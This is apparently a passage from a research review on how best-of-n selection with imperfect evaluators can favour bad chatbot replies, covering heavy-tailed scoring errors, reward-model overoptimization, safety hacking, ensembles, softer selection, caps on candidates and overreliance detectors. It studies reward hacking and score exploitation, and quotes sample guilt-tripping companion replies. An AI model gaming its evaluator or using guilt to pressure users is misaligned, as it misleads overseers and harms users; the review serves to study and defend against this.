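| 30 | over 99.9% | 73% | 53% | under 0.1% |

With normally distributed errors, each further point of error is much less likely than the one before, so as scores rise, high quality becomes a better explanation than large error. Gui and colleagues prove that adding candidates in this case never lowers average quality, and that quality approaches the best possible level, although very slowly.

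If the score's error has an exponential tail, each additional point makes an error less likely by the same factor. A score of 30 is then no better evidence of quality than a score of 3, and the benefit of more candidates levels off.

When a score's errors have heavy tails, an error of 30 is almost as common as one of 29, so an extreme score is almost no help in identifying good replies. With enough candidates, the chosen reply is on average no better than one picked at random. If a moderate number of candidates did better than that, there must be a best number, and going beyond it wastes computation and makes the replies worse.

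*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports a simulation with up to 65,536 candidates. When the error was normally distributed, the true value of the chosen candidate kept rising as the number of candidates grew. When the error followed the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, the true value never rose significantly above the average. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the winner's expected score grows only as a power of log *n*. It concludes that best-of-n avoids the most severe failures, but is less reassuring about reinforcement learning, which retrains the chatbot to earn higher scores. This bound limits how far the score can rise, but doesn't ensure that quality rises with it.

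A score from 1 to 5 can't have heavy tails, but it can still cause the same selection problem as a score that does. Squeezing an unbounded score into that range keeps the replies in the same order, so the software makes the same choices.

### Pressure in caring language

The last column of the table shows the most worrying case for a coercion score, in which errors are largest on bad replies. Even normally distributed errors can then make selection worse than random choice. Bad replies score lower on average, but their scores vary so much that they take both the lowest and the highest places. Gui and colleagues prove that, as *n* grows, the quality of the chosen reply approaches the level with the largest error variance. If that is the worst level, selection eventually returns the worst replies.

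A coercion evaluator that mostly detects orders could easily have errors of this kind. Suppose that a user tells a companion app they are going out with friends, and the app writes these three candidates:

- "You're not going. Stay here and talk to me."
- "Have a great time! Text me tomorrow if you feel like it."
- "Of course you should go, if that's what you want. I'll be fine on my own, I suppose. I only worry because nobody else looks after you the way I do."

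The evaluator gives the blunt order a bad score, the considerate reply with its two harmless imperatives a middling one, and the guilt-inducing reply the best. Coercive replies therefore receive both very good and very bad scores, while considerate ones fall in between. With two or three candidates, the software will usually avoid the blunt order and may well return the considerate reply. With 64, one is much more likely to resemble the guilt-inducing reply.

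Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a rough formula for the point at which bad replies catch up. If good replies have mean score μ_g and standard deviation σ_g, and bad ones have a lower mean μ_b and a larger standard deviation σ_b, the best bad reply matches the best good one at about:

*n** = exp[(μ_g − μ_b)² / (2(σ_b − σ_g)²)]

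If the means are one point apart and the good replies have a standard deviation of 1, then *n** is about 260 when the bad replies have a standard deviation of 1.3, but only about 7 when they have one of 1.5. The 7 is only a rough figure, because the formula's approximation is poor for small *n*. Even so, a modest change in how consistently the evaluator scores coercive replies could determine whether the system is safe or harmful.

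### Experiments with simulated and real scores

Gui and colleagues first tested the theory on simulated candidates, with *n* up to 512. In the main set of 54 conditions, quality eventually declined in every condition with clearly heavy-tailed errors and in none with normal or exponential errors. A higher correlation between score and quality delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With the heaviest tails, quality peaked at 12 candidates when the correlation was .5 and at 32 when it was .95.

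When errors were then made largest for low-quality candidates, the quality of the selected candidate eventually declined in four of six conditions. In the worst condition, quality peaked when the score chose from four candidates, and by 512 it was lower than under random choice. In another, the score ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly, but quality still fell after 32 candidates.

Real evaluators did much better. Gui and colleagues used public data containing 32 responses to each prompt from four language models, on five kinds of task with answers that software can check. Thirteen reward models scored every response. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was at least as accurate as the average response. All six exceptions were on one task, writing short Python programs.

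| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best *n* | Loss in correct programs by *n* = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

For the four models with a best *n* of 1, any selection did worse than a random pick. Being large did not prevent this, since Nemotron has 340 billion parameters. All six evaluators ranked programs at about chance level or worse, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the problem. None was the harder-to-detect case that the theory allows, an evaluator that is good overall and bad only at the top. Across all 65 combinations, low ranking accuracy was almost as good as a measure based on the top of the ranking at identifying the cases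 where fewer candidates would help (an AUC of 0.972 against 0.983).

The same reward model could also be safe with one chatbot and harmful with another. The eighth of programs that Eurus scored highest was 13 percentage points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B wrote the programs, but 13 points less accurate than average when Claude 3 Haiku wrote them. A developer who replaces the chatbot and keeps the evaluator therefore can't assume the old test results still apply.

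The wrong programs with high scores tended to look polished. They were about 13 per cent longer than other wrong programs, slightly more likely to be valid Python, and more likely to come with an explanation outside the code. Gui and colleagues caution that these features may not have caused the high scores.

In a separate experiment on mathematics problems with 256 answers each, accuracy clearly declined only when the reward model Tulu-3 scored each answer without its question. Accuracy peaked at four candidates and was six points lower by 256. The missing question didn't fully explain this, because the decline was no longer clear when a placeholder replaced the question. The change in input format may have caused much of the decline. A developer could also change the format by accident when joining a conversation to a reply.

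Yano and colleagues, who also studied mathematics and programming, found warning signs more often. They used six leading reward models to score 10,000 responses to each problem. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong responses often varied more, a pattern that eventually makes selection fail. The two studies are compatible if the failures mostly occur when *n* is above 32.

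### Open-ended replies

These results leave it largely unknown how selection affects scores for coercion, dependency and autonomy support. Researchers can test a program by running it, but only people can judge whether a reply uses guilt, and nobody seems to have plotted quality against score rank for any of the three constructs. Most of the reward models were also far larger than the small encoders that developers use for these scores. Programming may be a better guide than mathematics, where selection mostly worked, because the high-scoring programs that failed looked good on the surface, as a reply that uses guilt in caring language can, though this is only an analogy.

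Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, come closer to the relational case because they studied open-ended replies. They took 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and had a language model write 256 replies to each. A safety filter removed the replies it classified as unsafe, and a reward model selected the highest-scoring reply from the rest. Another classifier then judged whether the selected reply was unsafe.

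| Ranking model | Unsafe choices, *n* = 1 | Unsafe choices, *n* = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |

The candidates and the filter were the same in both rows, so the ranking model alone caused the difference. At 256 candidates, only 1.6 per cent of choices were unsafe because no safe reply had passed the filter. In the other unsafe choices, a safe reply was available but the ranking model scored it lower. If a developer removed replies with high coercion scores and then picked the one that scored highest for support, a coercive reply that the filter had missed might win because it sounded warm. The experiment shows that selection can favor unsafe replies that pass the filter, but also that it can reduce harm when the ranking model happens to favor safe ones. A classifier made the final judgments, so it may have wrongly labeled some choices unsafe.

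*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a related effect in models that control robots. As the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favored actions whose predicted scores were too high.

### From the 2022 scaling laws to the 2026 revision

The best-known demonstration that selection can go too far is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true standard, which they called "gold". They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments and used the proxies to select replies. As *n* grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to climb. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence,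 the gain in the gold score closely followed:

gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

The α term represents the initial benefit of selection, and the β term represents the growing loss from exploitation. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at *d* = 2, which is a divergence of 4, or about 150 candidates. The researchers fitted the formula to results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it beyond that range by predicting results for up to 60,000.

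Larger proxies gained more and lost less. This is a concern for small evaluators because an encoder with 82 million parameters is near the lower end of the range tested. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues note that independent, normally distributed errors could not have produced the decline. They suspect that strong selection favors replies unlike those in the training data, where a feature such as length no longer correlates with quality.

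They could not describe the effect of the amount of training data with a simple formula. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log *M*, *K*)

More candidates increase *K*, but once *K* exceeds roughly log *M*, the data can't support further gains and the risk of exploitation grows. In the theoretical model, quality follows a bell curve and the gain can't exceed √(2*K*) standard deviations. For five candidates, that limit is 1.27, slightly above the 1.16 that a perfect evaluator would achieve.

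To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gain achieved and log *M* explained 99.0 per cent, a difference too small to separate the two. For the larger proxies, √log *M* fitted significantly better when the labels contained no noise. The pattern also held approximately when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

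The current evidence therefore suggests that returns to data diminish very quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the cost of labeling by 500 but raises √log *M* by only 40 per cent. It also suggests that no fixed number of candidates is safe for every evaluator, because the number worth drawing depends on how much data the evaluator was trained on.

Neither study used human judges, and both measured success by agreement with the "gold" model that supplied the training labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out a second source of error, the difference between the labels and what people want. For a coercion score, that difference includes everything the raters missed. If they overlooked guilt-tripping in caring language, the gold score would keep rising as best-of-n selection chose more of it.

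## Detecting and limiting exploitation of the score

Sharma and colleagues ran the best-of-n experiment closest to coercion and dependency as part of their study of disempowerment in conversations with Claude. They tested whether the kind of score companies use to train chatbots is higher for replies that take decisions away from users.

### Selection with a general preference score

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations whose last message invited a disempowering reply, for instance by asking what to do. A smaller model, instructed to give firm directions and never express doubt, replied to each conversation ten times, and the researchers kept the 360 conversations most likely to produce disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each of these without that instruction, and Opus 4.5 graded whether each reply supported disempowerment.

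Sharma and colleagues selected among these replies in three ways. One used a standard preference model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. The other two were artificial extremes that used the grader's own labels, one always avoiding disempowering replies and the other always choosing them. With the standard model, the rate of disempowering replies changed little as the number of candidates grew.

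On these prompts, the general preference score was almost useless for avoiding disempowerment. A developer can't assume that a chatbot that picks replies people tend to like will also leave decisions to users. The average could still hide opposite effects on different prompts, and prompts built to invite bad replies reveal little about ordinary conversations.

One published example shows how hard the judgment can be. A tired user with a report due had not eaten and asked the chatbot to "just decide for me". The preference model scored a reply that ordered the user to stop, eat and then work for 45 minutes at 0.838. It scored a reply that gave much the same advice but ended by asking what sounded more doable at −0.139. A rater could defend the first reply, since the user had asked for a decision. Sharma and colleagues picked such pairs to illustrate the preference, so the pairs don't show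 how common it is.

The experiment does not show how well a dedicated evaluator would do. An evaluator that reproduced the grader's labels perfectly would match the artificial selector that avoids disempowerment, but that selector is guaranteed to succeed because the same labels choose and grade the replies. The labels were also noisy. Sharma and colleagues found replies that had received different labels for no apparent reason, and replies with identical advice that differed only in a phrase such as "but you know best". An evaluator trained on these labels could learn to look for the phrase, and selection would then pick replies that give orders and include it.

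### Forecasting the gain from repeated ratings

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate how much selection will improve human ratings before anyone runs it. They need a sample of items, perhaps 300, that at least two people have rated. Their forecast is:

gain ≈ A√*d* + B*d*

Here *d* is the KL divergence between the selected items and the original ones. A measures how closely the score follows human-rated quality, and equals √2 × ρ × σ, where ρ is their correlation and σ is the standard deviation of quality. With a correlation of .5 and a standard deviation of 0.6 points, A is 0.42. B measures how the benefit bends as selection gets stronger. If *Z* is the score in standard deviations from its mean and *J* is quality minus its mean, then:

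B = E[*JZ*²] − ⅔ × E[*JZ*] × E[*Z*³]

The first term is negative when items with extreme scores, high or low, are worse than average. The second corrects for a lopsided distribution of scores. If A is positive, a negative B means returns are starting to diminish.

Choi and colleagues tested the forecast on ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They estimated A and B from 30 per cent of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. In three of the four settings, one person's ratings served as the score and the other raters' ratings as the measure of quality. The rating scales differ, so the rows can't be compared.

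| Material and score | Average gain at *d* = 0.10 | Average error, A only | Average error, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human rater | 0.215 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Translations, human rater | 0.852 | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| Stories, human rater | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

The full forecast's errors were between 4 and 17 per cent of the gain. A forecast based on the spread of the scores and ratings, ignoring how well they agree, had an error of 0.151 for GPT-4o, which is worse than predicting no gain at all. Some simpler curve-fitting methods did about as well as the formula, so its main advantage is that A and B are easy to interpret.

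A developer can't use the forecast directly for best-of-n because Choi and colleagues checked it only up to *d* = 0.10, and even best-of-2 normally has a divergence of log 2 − ½, or 0.193. Only four of the 2,101 best-of-n cases they examined fell inside that range. All four were best-of-2 on summaries where at least 85 per cent of items tied for the top score, so selection could change little.

The formula also assumes a gentler kind of selection, which multiplies each item's probability by a factor that rises smoothly with its score. Two kinds of selection with the same divergence can produce different gains. If score and quality follow a joint normal distribution, B is zero and the formula predicts a gain of 0.62ρσ for best-of-2, but the true gain is 0.56ρσ. A developer could stay within the range by using best-of-2 on a random selection of just under three-quarters of turns and picking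 a candidate at random on the rest, which would lose about a quarter of the benefit.

The tests mostly pooled items from different prompts, whereas a chatbot has to choose among replies to one prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), which used 5,000 prompts with four replies each, a prompted judge's scores correlated .47 with the reference labels overall but only .27 within prompts. Choosing the replies it scored highest captured 21 per cent of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice. Coarse scoring contributed, since the judge gave both replies the same score in 67 per cent of pairs. In a test with two replies per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement it captured from 21 to 61 per cent. A small evaluator's decimal scores rarely tie, but rounding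 them to whole levels would create the same problem.

### Held-out graders

A grader that took no part in selection avoids the circularity in Manir and Oates's evaluation. Its scores will improve only if it shares something with the selecting evaluator, which could be sensitivity to coercion or a common error, as happened with related metrics in machine translation.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that testing on new prompts can reveal that a system has memorized particular cases, while scoring with a new evaluator can reveal that it exploits faults in the old one. Manir and Oates's test on held-out prompts provides only the first kind of check.

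Graders can also disagree about whether selection helped. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared two held-out judges from different model families, whose rankings correlated .42 on school mathematics problems and −.21 on open-ended prompts. Judging coercion is much more like judging replies to open-ended prompts, so a developer should first check the grader against human ratings of several replies to the same prompt.

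A held-out grader loses its independence if the developer keeps consulting it. Someone who tries twenty sets of weights and publishes the one with the highest grader score has used the grader for selection. Wahi recommends restricting what information from the evaluation data reaches the optimizing process and keeping a final evaluation set untouched.

### Fresh human ratings

The most direct check is to show people the selected reply and a randomly chosen candidate for the same prompt, without revealing which is which, and have them rate both. The average difference in ratings estimates the real gain from selection.

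Existing ratings of ordinary replies are a poor substitute for ratings of selected replies, because selected replies come from the top of the ranking. Choi and colleagues give (2*n* − 1)/*n*² as the fraction of a sample that remains effective after best-of-*n* selection. A thousand rated replies therefore give an effective sample size of about 360 for estimating the quality of best-of-5, but only about 31 for best-of-64.

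To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.16 points, the size of Manir and Oates's reduction in coercion scores, a developer would need about 310 pairs of ratings if the differences between paired ratings have a standard deviation of one point. At 30 seconds per rating, this would take one person about five hours. If the real fall is half as large, the study needs about 1,200 pairs.

Raters should also mark specific faults, because an average can improve while a rare harm becomes more common. In the earlier example of gentle guilt, best-of-5 selection improved the average but also made guilt more common. Among 300 pairs, about 30 of the selected replies would use guilt, compared with 6 of the random ones. This difference is easy to notice if the rating form includes an item for guilt.

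Fresh ratings can fail to detect exploitation of the score if the new raters overlook what the original raters overlooked. Recruiting different people and giving them separately written instructions reduces this risk. The developer has to repeat at least part of the study after changing the chatbot, the evaluator or the number of candidates.

### Ensembles and shared errors

An ensemble averages the scores of several evaluators, so that a reply can't win by fooling only one of them. If each of *J* evaluators has errors with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is:

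σ² × (1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*)

Afrin and Shihab convert this into an effective number of independent evaluators, *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)ρ).

| Correlation between errors | 4 evaluators | 20 evaluators | Unlimited evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 20.0 | no limit |
| .2 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| .5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| .8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Evaluators trained on the same labels will usually have correlated errors. Averaging their scores reduces the error that comes from individual training runs, but not the error that comes from the labels. If the raters treated gentle guilt-tripping as harmless, twenty encoders trained on their ratings will all give it a low coercion score.

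Evaluators that share an error agree with each other, so the developer can't find the error by looking for disagreement. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect it from the scores alone, because the same scores would result if the replies really were as good as rated. The developer needs outside evidence, such as human ratings.

In one test, four evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar problem among general-purpose language models. When models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that adding models does not necessarily reduce an ensemble's error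 to zero when every pair of models has equally correlated errors.

Ensembles can still help. Afrin and Shihab had evaluators choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Five evaluators together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single evaluators did on average. The gain is modest, but the model that wrote the answers was right only 3 per cent of the time, so there were few correct answers to choose from.

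Afrin and Shihab also cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles work better when their members differ before training on the ratings. Five copies of DistilRoBERTa that differ only in the random order of their training data are therefore a weak ensemble. Different encoders should help more. To reduce errors in the labels themselves, the developer would need evaluators trained on ratings from different people, preferably using separately written rubrics.

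### Softer selection

Best-of-n always returns the top-scoring reply, so a rare but serious scoring error does the most damage when it puts a bad reply at the top. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose choosing at random from a top fraction of the candidates instead. With 64 candidates and a fraction of one-eighth, the software would pick one of the top eight.

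The table applies this rule to the earlier example of an evaluator that ranks gentle guilt too high.

| Choice from 64 candidates | Average quality (1 to 5) | Chosen replies that use guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Top reply | 2.17 | 73% |
| Random from top 8 | 3.46 | 16% |
| Random from top 32 | 3.39 | 4% |
| Random from all 64 | 2.95 | 2% |

Choosing from the top half instead of the top eighth slightly lowers average quality but produces a quarter as many guilt-inducing replies. The top half is the better choice if avoiding those replies matters more than the lost quality.

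Sriraman and Block prove a performance guarantee for their rule that doesn't weaken as the number of candidates grows, because the chosen fraction roughly limits how much more likely any reply can become. They measure performance by win rate, the chance that a selected reply is better than an ordinary one. Win rate seems a poor fit for coercion, since it treats a slightly pushy reply and a threatening one as the same loss. They also prove that ordinary best-of-n is close to optimal for win rate when *n* is well chosen, and expect it to remain the usual method.

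*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses soft best-of-n to limit exploitation, giving every candidate some chance of being chosen. The probability of choosing a candidate with score *s* is proportional to *e*^(λ*s*). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. In a simulation where score and quality moved in opposite directions for the top 5 per cent of replies, a well-chosen λ raised expected quality by about 10 per cent over best-of-n from around 50 candidates.

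Both methods have a setting that somebody must tune against trustworthy ratings. Neither helps if the evaluator's mistakes extend throughout the top of the ranking, because a random choice from a bad group is likely to be bad.

### Pessimistic rules

A pessimistic rule guards against very good scores that may be wrong. One version uses the worst score from any evaluator in an ensemble, and another subtracts a penalty when the evaluators disagree. If three evaluators score a reply 1.2, 1.4 and 3.8 for coercion, the first version uses 3.8. This keeps a reply from scoring well because of one evaluator's fault, but it does not help if all three miss gentle guilt-tripping. In Afrin and Shihab's mathematics test, neither version was clearly better than a plain average.

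Another version limits how strongly selection can concentrate on high scores. It rejects candidates below a threshold and selects among the rest with probability proportional to how far each exceeds it. Wachi and colleagues tested a pessimistic rule of this kind in a simulation where 1 per cent of candidates were unsafe, passed the safety filter and had unusually variable scores. Under best-of-n, the share of unsafe choices rose from about 2 per cent with one candidate to almost 100 per cent with 8,192. The pessimistic rule greatly reduced this rise.

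The pessimistic rule did worse than best-of-n in one of the experiments with real language models. With 256 candidates and the ranking model Skywork, it chose unsafe replies 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.8 per cent for best-of-n. Skywork tended to rank safe replies above unsafe ones, so trusting its scores less discarded useful information. Pessimism therefore protects against a bad ranking but leads to worse replies when the evaluator is good.

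### A cap on the number of candidates

Limiting *n* is the simplest safeguard, and it also saves computation because the chatbot writes fewer replies. But a cap works only if the evaluator's faults are rare among ordinary replies, as an example from Wahi shows. In it, two evaluators score a chatbot's five possible replies from 0 to 1.

| Reply | Probability | True quality | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
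|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A random reply has an average quality of 0.31. The first evaluator overrates replies d and e, which the chatbot seldom writes. When this evaluator chooses among the candidates, quality peaks at 0.68 with eight and falls to 0.35 with 64, so a cap of eight works well. The second evaluator overrates the chatbot's most common reply, and quality falls to 0.18 with two candidates. If a coercion evaluator misses a form of pressure that the chatbot uses all the time, the safe cap is one candidate, which means no selection.

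HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best number of candidates, *n*, using a set of replies that have both an evaluator's score and a trusted score. It calculates the average quality that each *n* would produce and looks for the point where adding candidates stops improving quality. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on evaluators with 44 million parameters, about half the size of DistilRoBERTa, and added 25 per cent label noise in some runs. When extra candidates eventually lowered quality, the method found a good stopping point. When selecting by the evaluator's score always lowered quality, the best setting was random choice.

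A larger reward model supplied the trusted scores in that test, so the results show that the method can find the peak in those scores, but not that people would prefer the replies. HedgeTune also looks for a single turning point, but quality can rise and fall more than once as *n* grows if it does so across the evaluator's ranking. With a cap as low as ten, it is easy to calculate the result for every *n* instead.

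The developer should choose the cap on *n* using one set of prompts and test it on another, because the *n* that looks best on a small set may do so by luck. The developer should also choose the cap again whenever the chatbot changes.

### Weighted sums of several scores

When software selects on a weighted sum, an evaluator's influence depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. If the scores vary independently among the candidates for one prompt, the share of the gain that comes from evaluator *k* is:

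*w*ₖ²σₖ² / Σ *w*ⱼ²σⱼ²

where *w* is an evaluator's weight and σ is the standard deviation of its scores among those candidates. By this formula, coercion's large share of the gain in Manir and Oates's system would require its scores to vary between two and three times as much as those for dependency or autonomy support. The large fall in coercion scores may therefore reflect a more variable evaluator, rather than a chatbot whose coercion was easiest to reduce.

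Random error makes scores more variable, so a bad evaluator can dominate a good one when their scores are combined. Suppose a coercion evaluator's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a dependency evaluator's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, and both have equal weight. The dependency evaluator then supplies 90 per cent of the improvement in the combined score, and the coercion score falls only about a third as far as it would if the software used that score alone. If the dependency scores are mostly noise, adding them loses most of the benefit of the coercion evaluator.

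Errors in different scores can also add up. If the coercion evaluator scores the guilt-inducing reply that begins "It's completely up to you, of course" at 1.0 when careful raters would give it 3.5, the error adds about 3.1 points to Manir and Oates's utility. If the autonomy evaluator also scores the reply two points too high, the total error is about 5.1 points, which no realistic difference in warmth could outweigh.

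Fitting the evaluators' weights to human ratings is better than dividing each score by its standard deviation, which would equalize the evaluators' influence but also magnify the random differences in an evaluator that barely distinguishes between replies. People would rate several replies to each of a few hundred prompts, and the developer would choose the weights that best predict their overall judgments within each prompt. An evaluator that adds nothing to the prediction would then get a weight near zero. A developer who thinks that no amount of warmth can excuse coercion could instead reject replies above a coercion threshold and rank the rest. High supportiveness could then no longer compensate for detected coercion, but it could still compensate for coercion that the evaluator misses.

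### Prompts and training

Developers can also optimize a score by revising the chatbot's instructions or training its weights. Wahi compares these two methods with selection and finds that all three can exploit the same fault, but the effects spread differently. Selection affects one reply at a time and can return only what the chatbot already writes. A revised instruction affects every later conversation, although anyone can read and undo it. Training stores the change in the model's parameters, where it is much harder to find.

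Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects had not changed. A chatbot instructed to say "it's your choice" in every reply could raise its autonomy score in the same way.

Wahi argues that none of the three methods is always safest. In the five-reply example, a limited form of prompt optimization ended with an average quality of 0.60 under the first evaluator but 0.04 under the second. Limiting the length of a prompt edit doesn't limit its effect on behavior, since one short sentence can change every reply.

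Combining the methods can make a fault worse. An instruction may make a misleading phrase common, selection may then favor replies that contain it, and training on those replies would make its use permanent. Best-of-n can raise a reply's probability only by a limited amount, but that limit does not apply to the increase the instruction has already caused. Human raters should therefore compare the final system with the original, even if the developer has tested each change separately.

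Wahi also recommends canaries, which are test cases designed to trigger an alarm when something goes wrong. For a coercion evaluator, a developer could write guilt-inducing replies, add one to each set of candidates in an offline test, and count how often it wins. Frequent wins would reveal a fault before any user saw such a reply. Canaries only test for the kinds of pressure their author thought of, so it helps to have several people write them.

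## Checking scores against trained coders and clinical experts

Trained coders have learned to apply a particular codebook, while clinical experts have formed their own views of what helps and what harms by treating people. When a coercion score agrees with coders who use the evaluator's own rubric, the evaluator is applying that rubric much as they do. Agreement with psychiatrists who have never seen the rubric suggests that the score probably captures something people outside the project would recognize as coercion.

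Neither result shows how a reply affected the user. Clinicians seldom learn that either, and experience doesn't always make them accurate. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians judged suicide risk only slightly better than chance.

Nobody seems to have compared a small classifier's scores for coercion, dependency or autonomy support with clinicians' ratings. The closest evidence comes from much larger language models prompted to detect related problems.

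### Signs of overreliance in users' messages

Nguyen and colleagues prompted three open models (Gemma 4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 4.7) to detect the 14 overreliance behaviors in their coding scheme. For each behavior, the prompt contained the codebook's definition and decision rules, one user message, and up to five messages before and after it. Some prompts also included seven worked examples from other users' conversations. The coders' majority labels served as the correct answers.

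Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct, and recall (or sensitivity) is the share of real cases that it flags. The F1 score combines the two. Nguyen and colleagues called a detector satisfactory if its F1 was at least .70 for messages that show the behavior and the average of that score and the F1 for messages that don't was at least .80. Twelve of the 14 behaviors had at least one version that met this standard.

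For each behavior, the researchers tested 24 versions, combining four scoring options (three models and a majority vote among them) with three kinds of prompt and reasoning switched on or off. The last column shows how many versions met the standard.

| Behavior | Transcripts containing it | Best F1 | Versions meeting the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting the AI's advice | 22 | .91 | 24 |
| Sharing private life | 35 | .85 | 19 |
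| Deferring to the AI about one's feelings | 13 | .93 | 15 |
| Relying on the AI for comfort | 16 | .78 | 8 |
| Feeling less alone | 4 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | .70 | 1 |
| Not needing to talk to others | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Compulsive return | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every version passed for trust in the AI's advice, so that result is solid. The result for genuine companionship is fragile because only one version in 24 passed, with an F1 of exactly .700, and the researchers picked that version using the same messages they used to score it. The perfect score for feeling less alone is probably based on two messages, since the published recall for that behavior is always 0, .5 or 1. Some of the 12 successes would therefore probably fail on new conversations.

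The two behaviors that no version detected, no longer wanting to talk to other people and failing to stop, are among the clearest signs of dependency. But the coders found only six examples of them in total, so the failure is weak evidence about the models.

The coders in this study were five of its authors, from computer science and communication, and the detectors' prompts came from their codebook, so agreement here also means agreement with the people who designed the scheme. The detectors could read messages after the one they were judging, which a live monitor can't do.

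### False alarms when a behavior is rare

The test sets contained one message with the behavior for every four without it. Real conversations contain far fewer positive messages, and precision depends heavily on the mix. If a share π of messages shows the behavior, and the detector flags a share *r* of those messages and a share *f* of the others, then:

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

The best detector of reliance for comfort had a precision of .793 and a recall of .775. For every 100 positive and 400 negative messages, it therefore flagged about 78 of the positives and 20 of the negatives, which makes *f* about 5 per cent.

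The coders found this behavior in 178 of 12,726 user messages, or 1.4 per cent. If recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the detector would find 138 of the 178 and raise about 635 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct.

| Share of messages with the behavior | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 20% (the test sets) | 79% |
| 5% | 45% |
| 1.4% (all the conversations) | 18% |
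| 0.1% | 1.5% |

The figure of 18 per cent is probably too low. Nguyen and colleagues made the test hard by drawing half of the negative messages from those that show some other overreliance behavior. In the whole collection, such messages make up only about 8.5 per cent of the negatives. If every false alarm in the test came from these messages, the detector would raise about 108 false alarms on the whole collection, and 56 per cent of its flags would be right. The true figure is probably between 18 and 56 per cent. Separate false-alarm rates for the two kinds of negative message would narrow the range. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading their precision figures as estimates for ordinary use.

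Whether such a detector is useful depends on what happens when it flags a conversation. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence. Asking the user a gentle question needs less evidence than cutting off access to a companion the user finds supportive.

They also recommend looking for repeated patterns. A user who sends 100 messages, none of them relying on the AI for comfort, would get about five flags, while a user who relies on it for comfort in 20 messages would get about 20. These totals are easy to tell apart even though single flags are unreliable. But counting flags doesn't help if a user's affectionate writing style sets off the detector every time.

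### Ratings within one level

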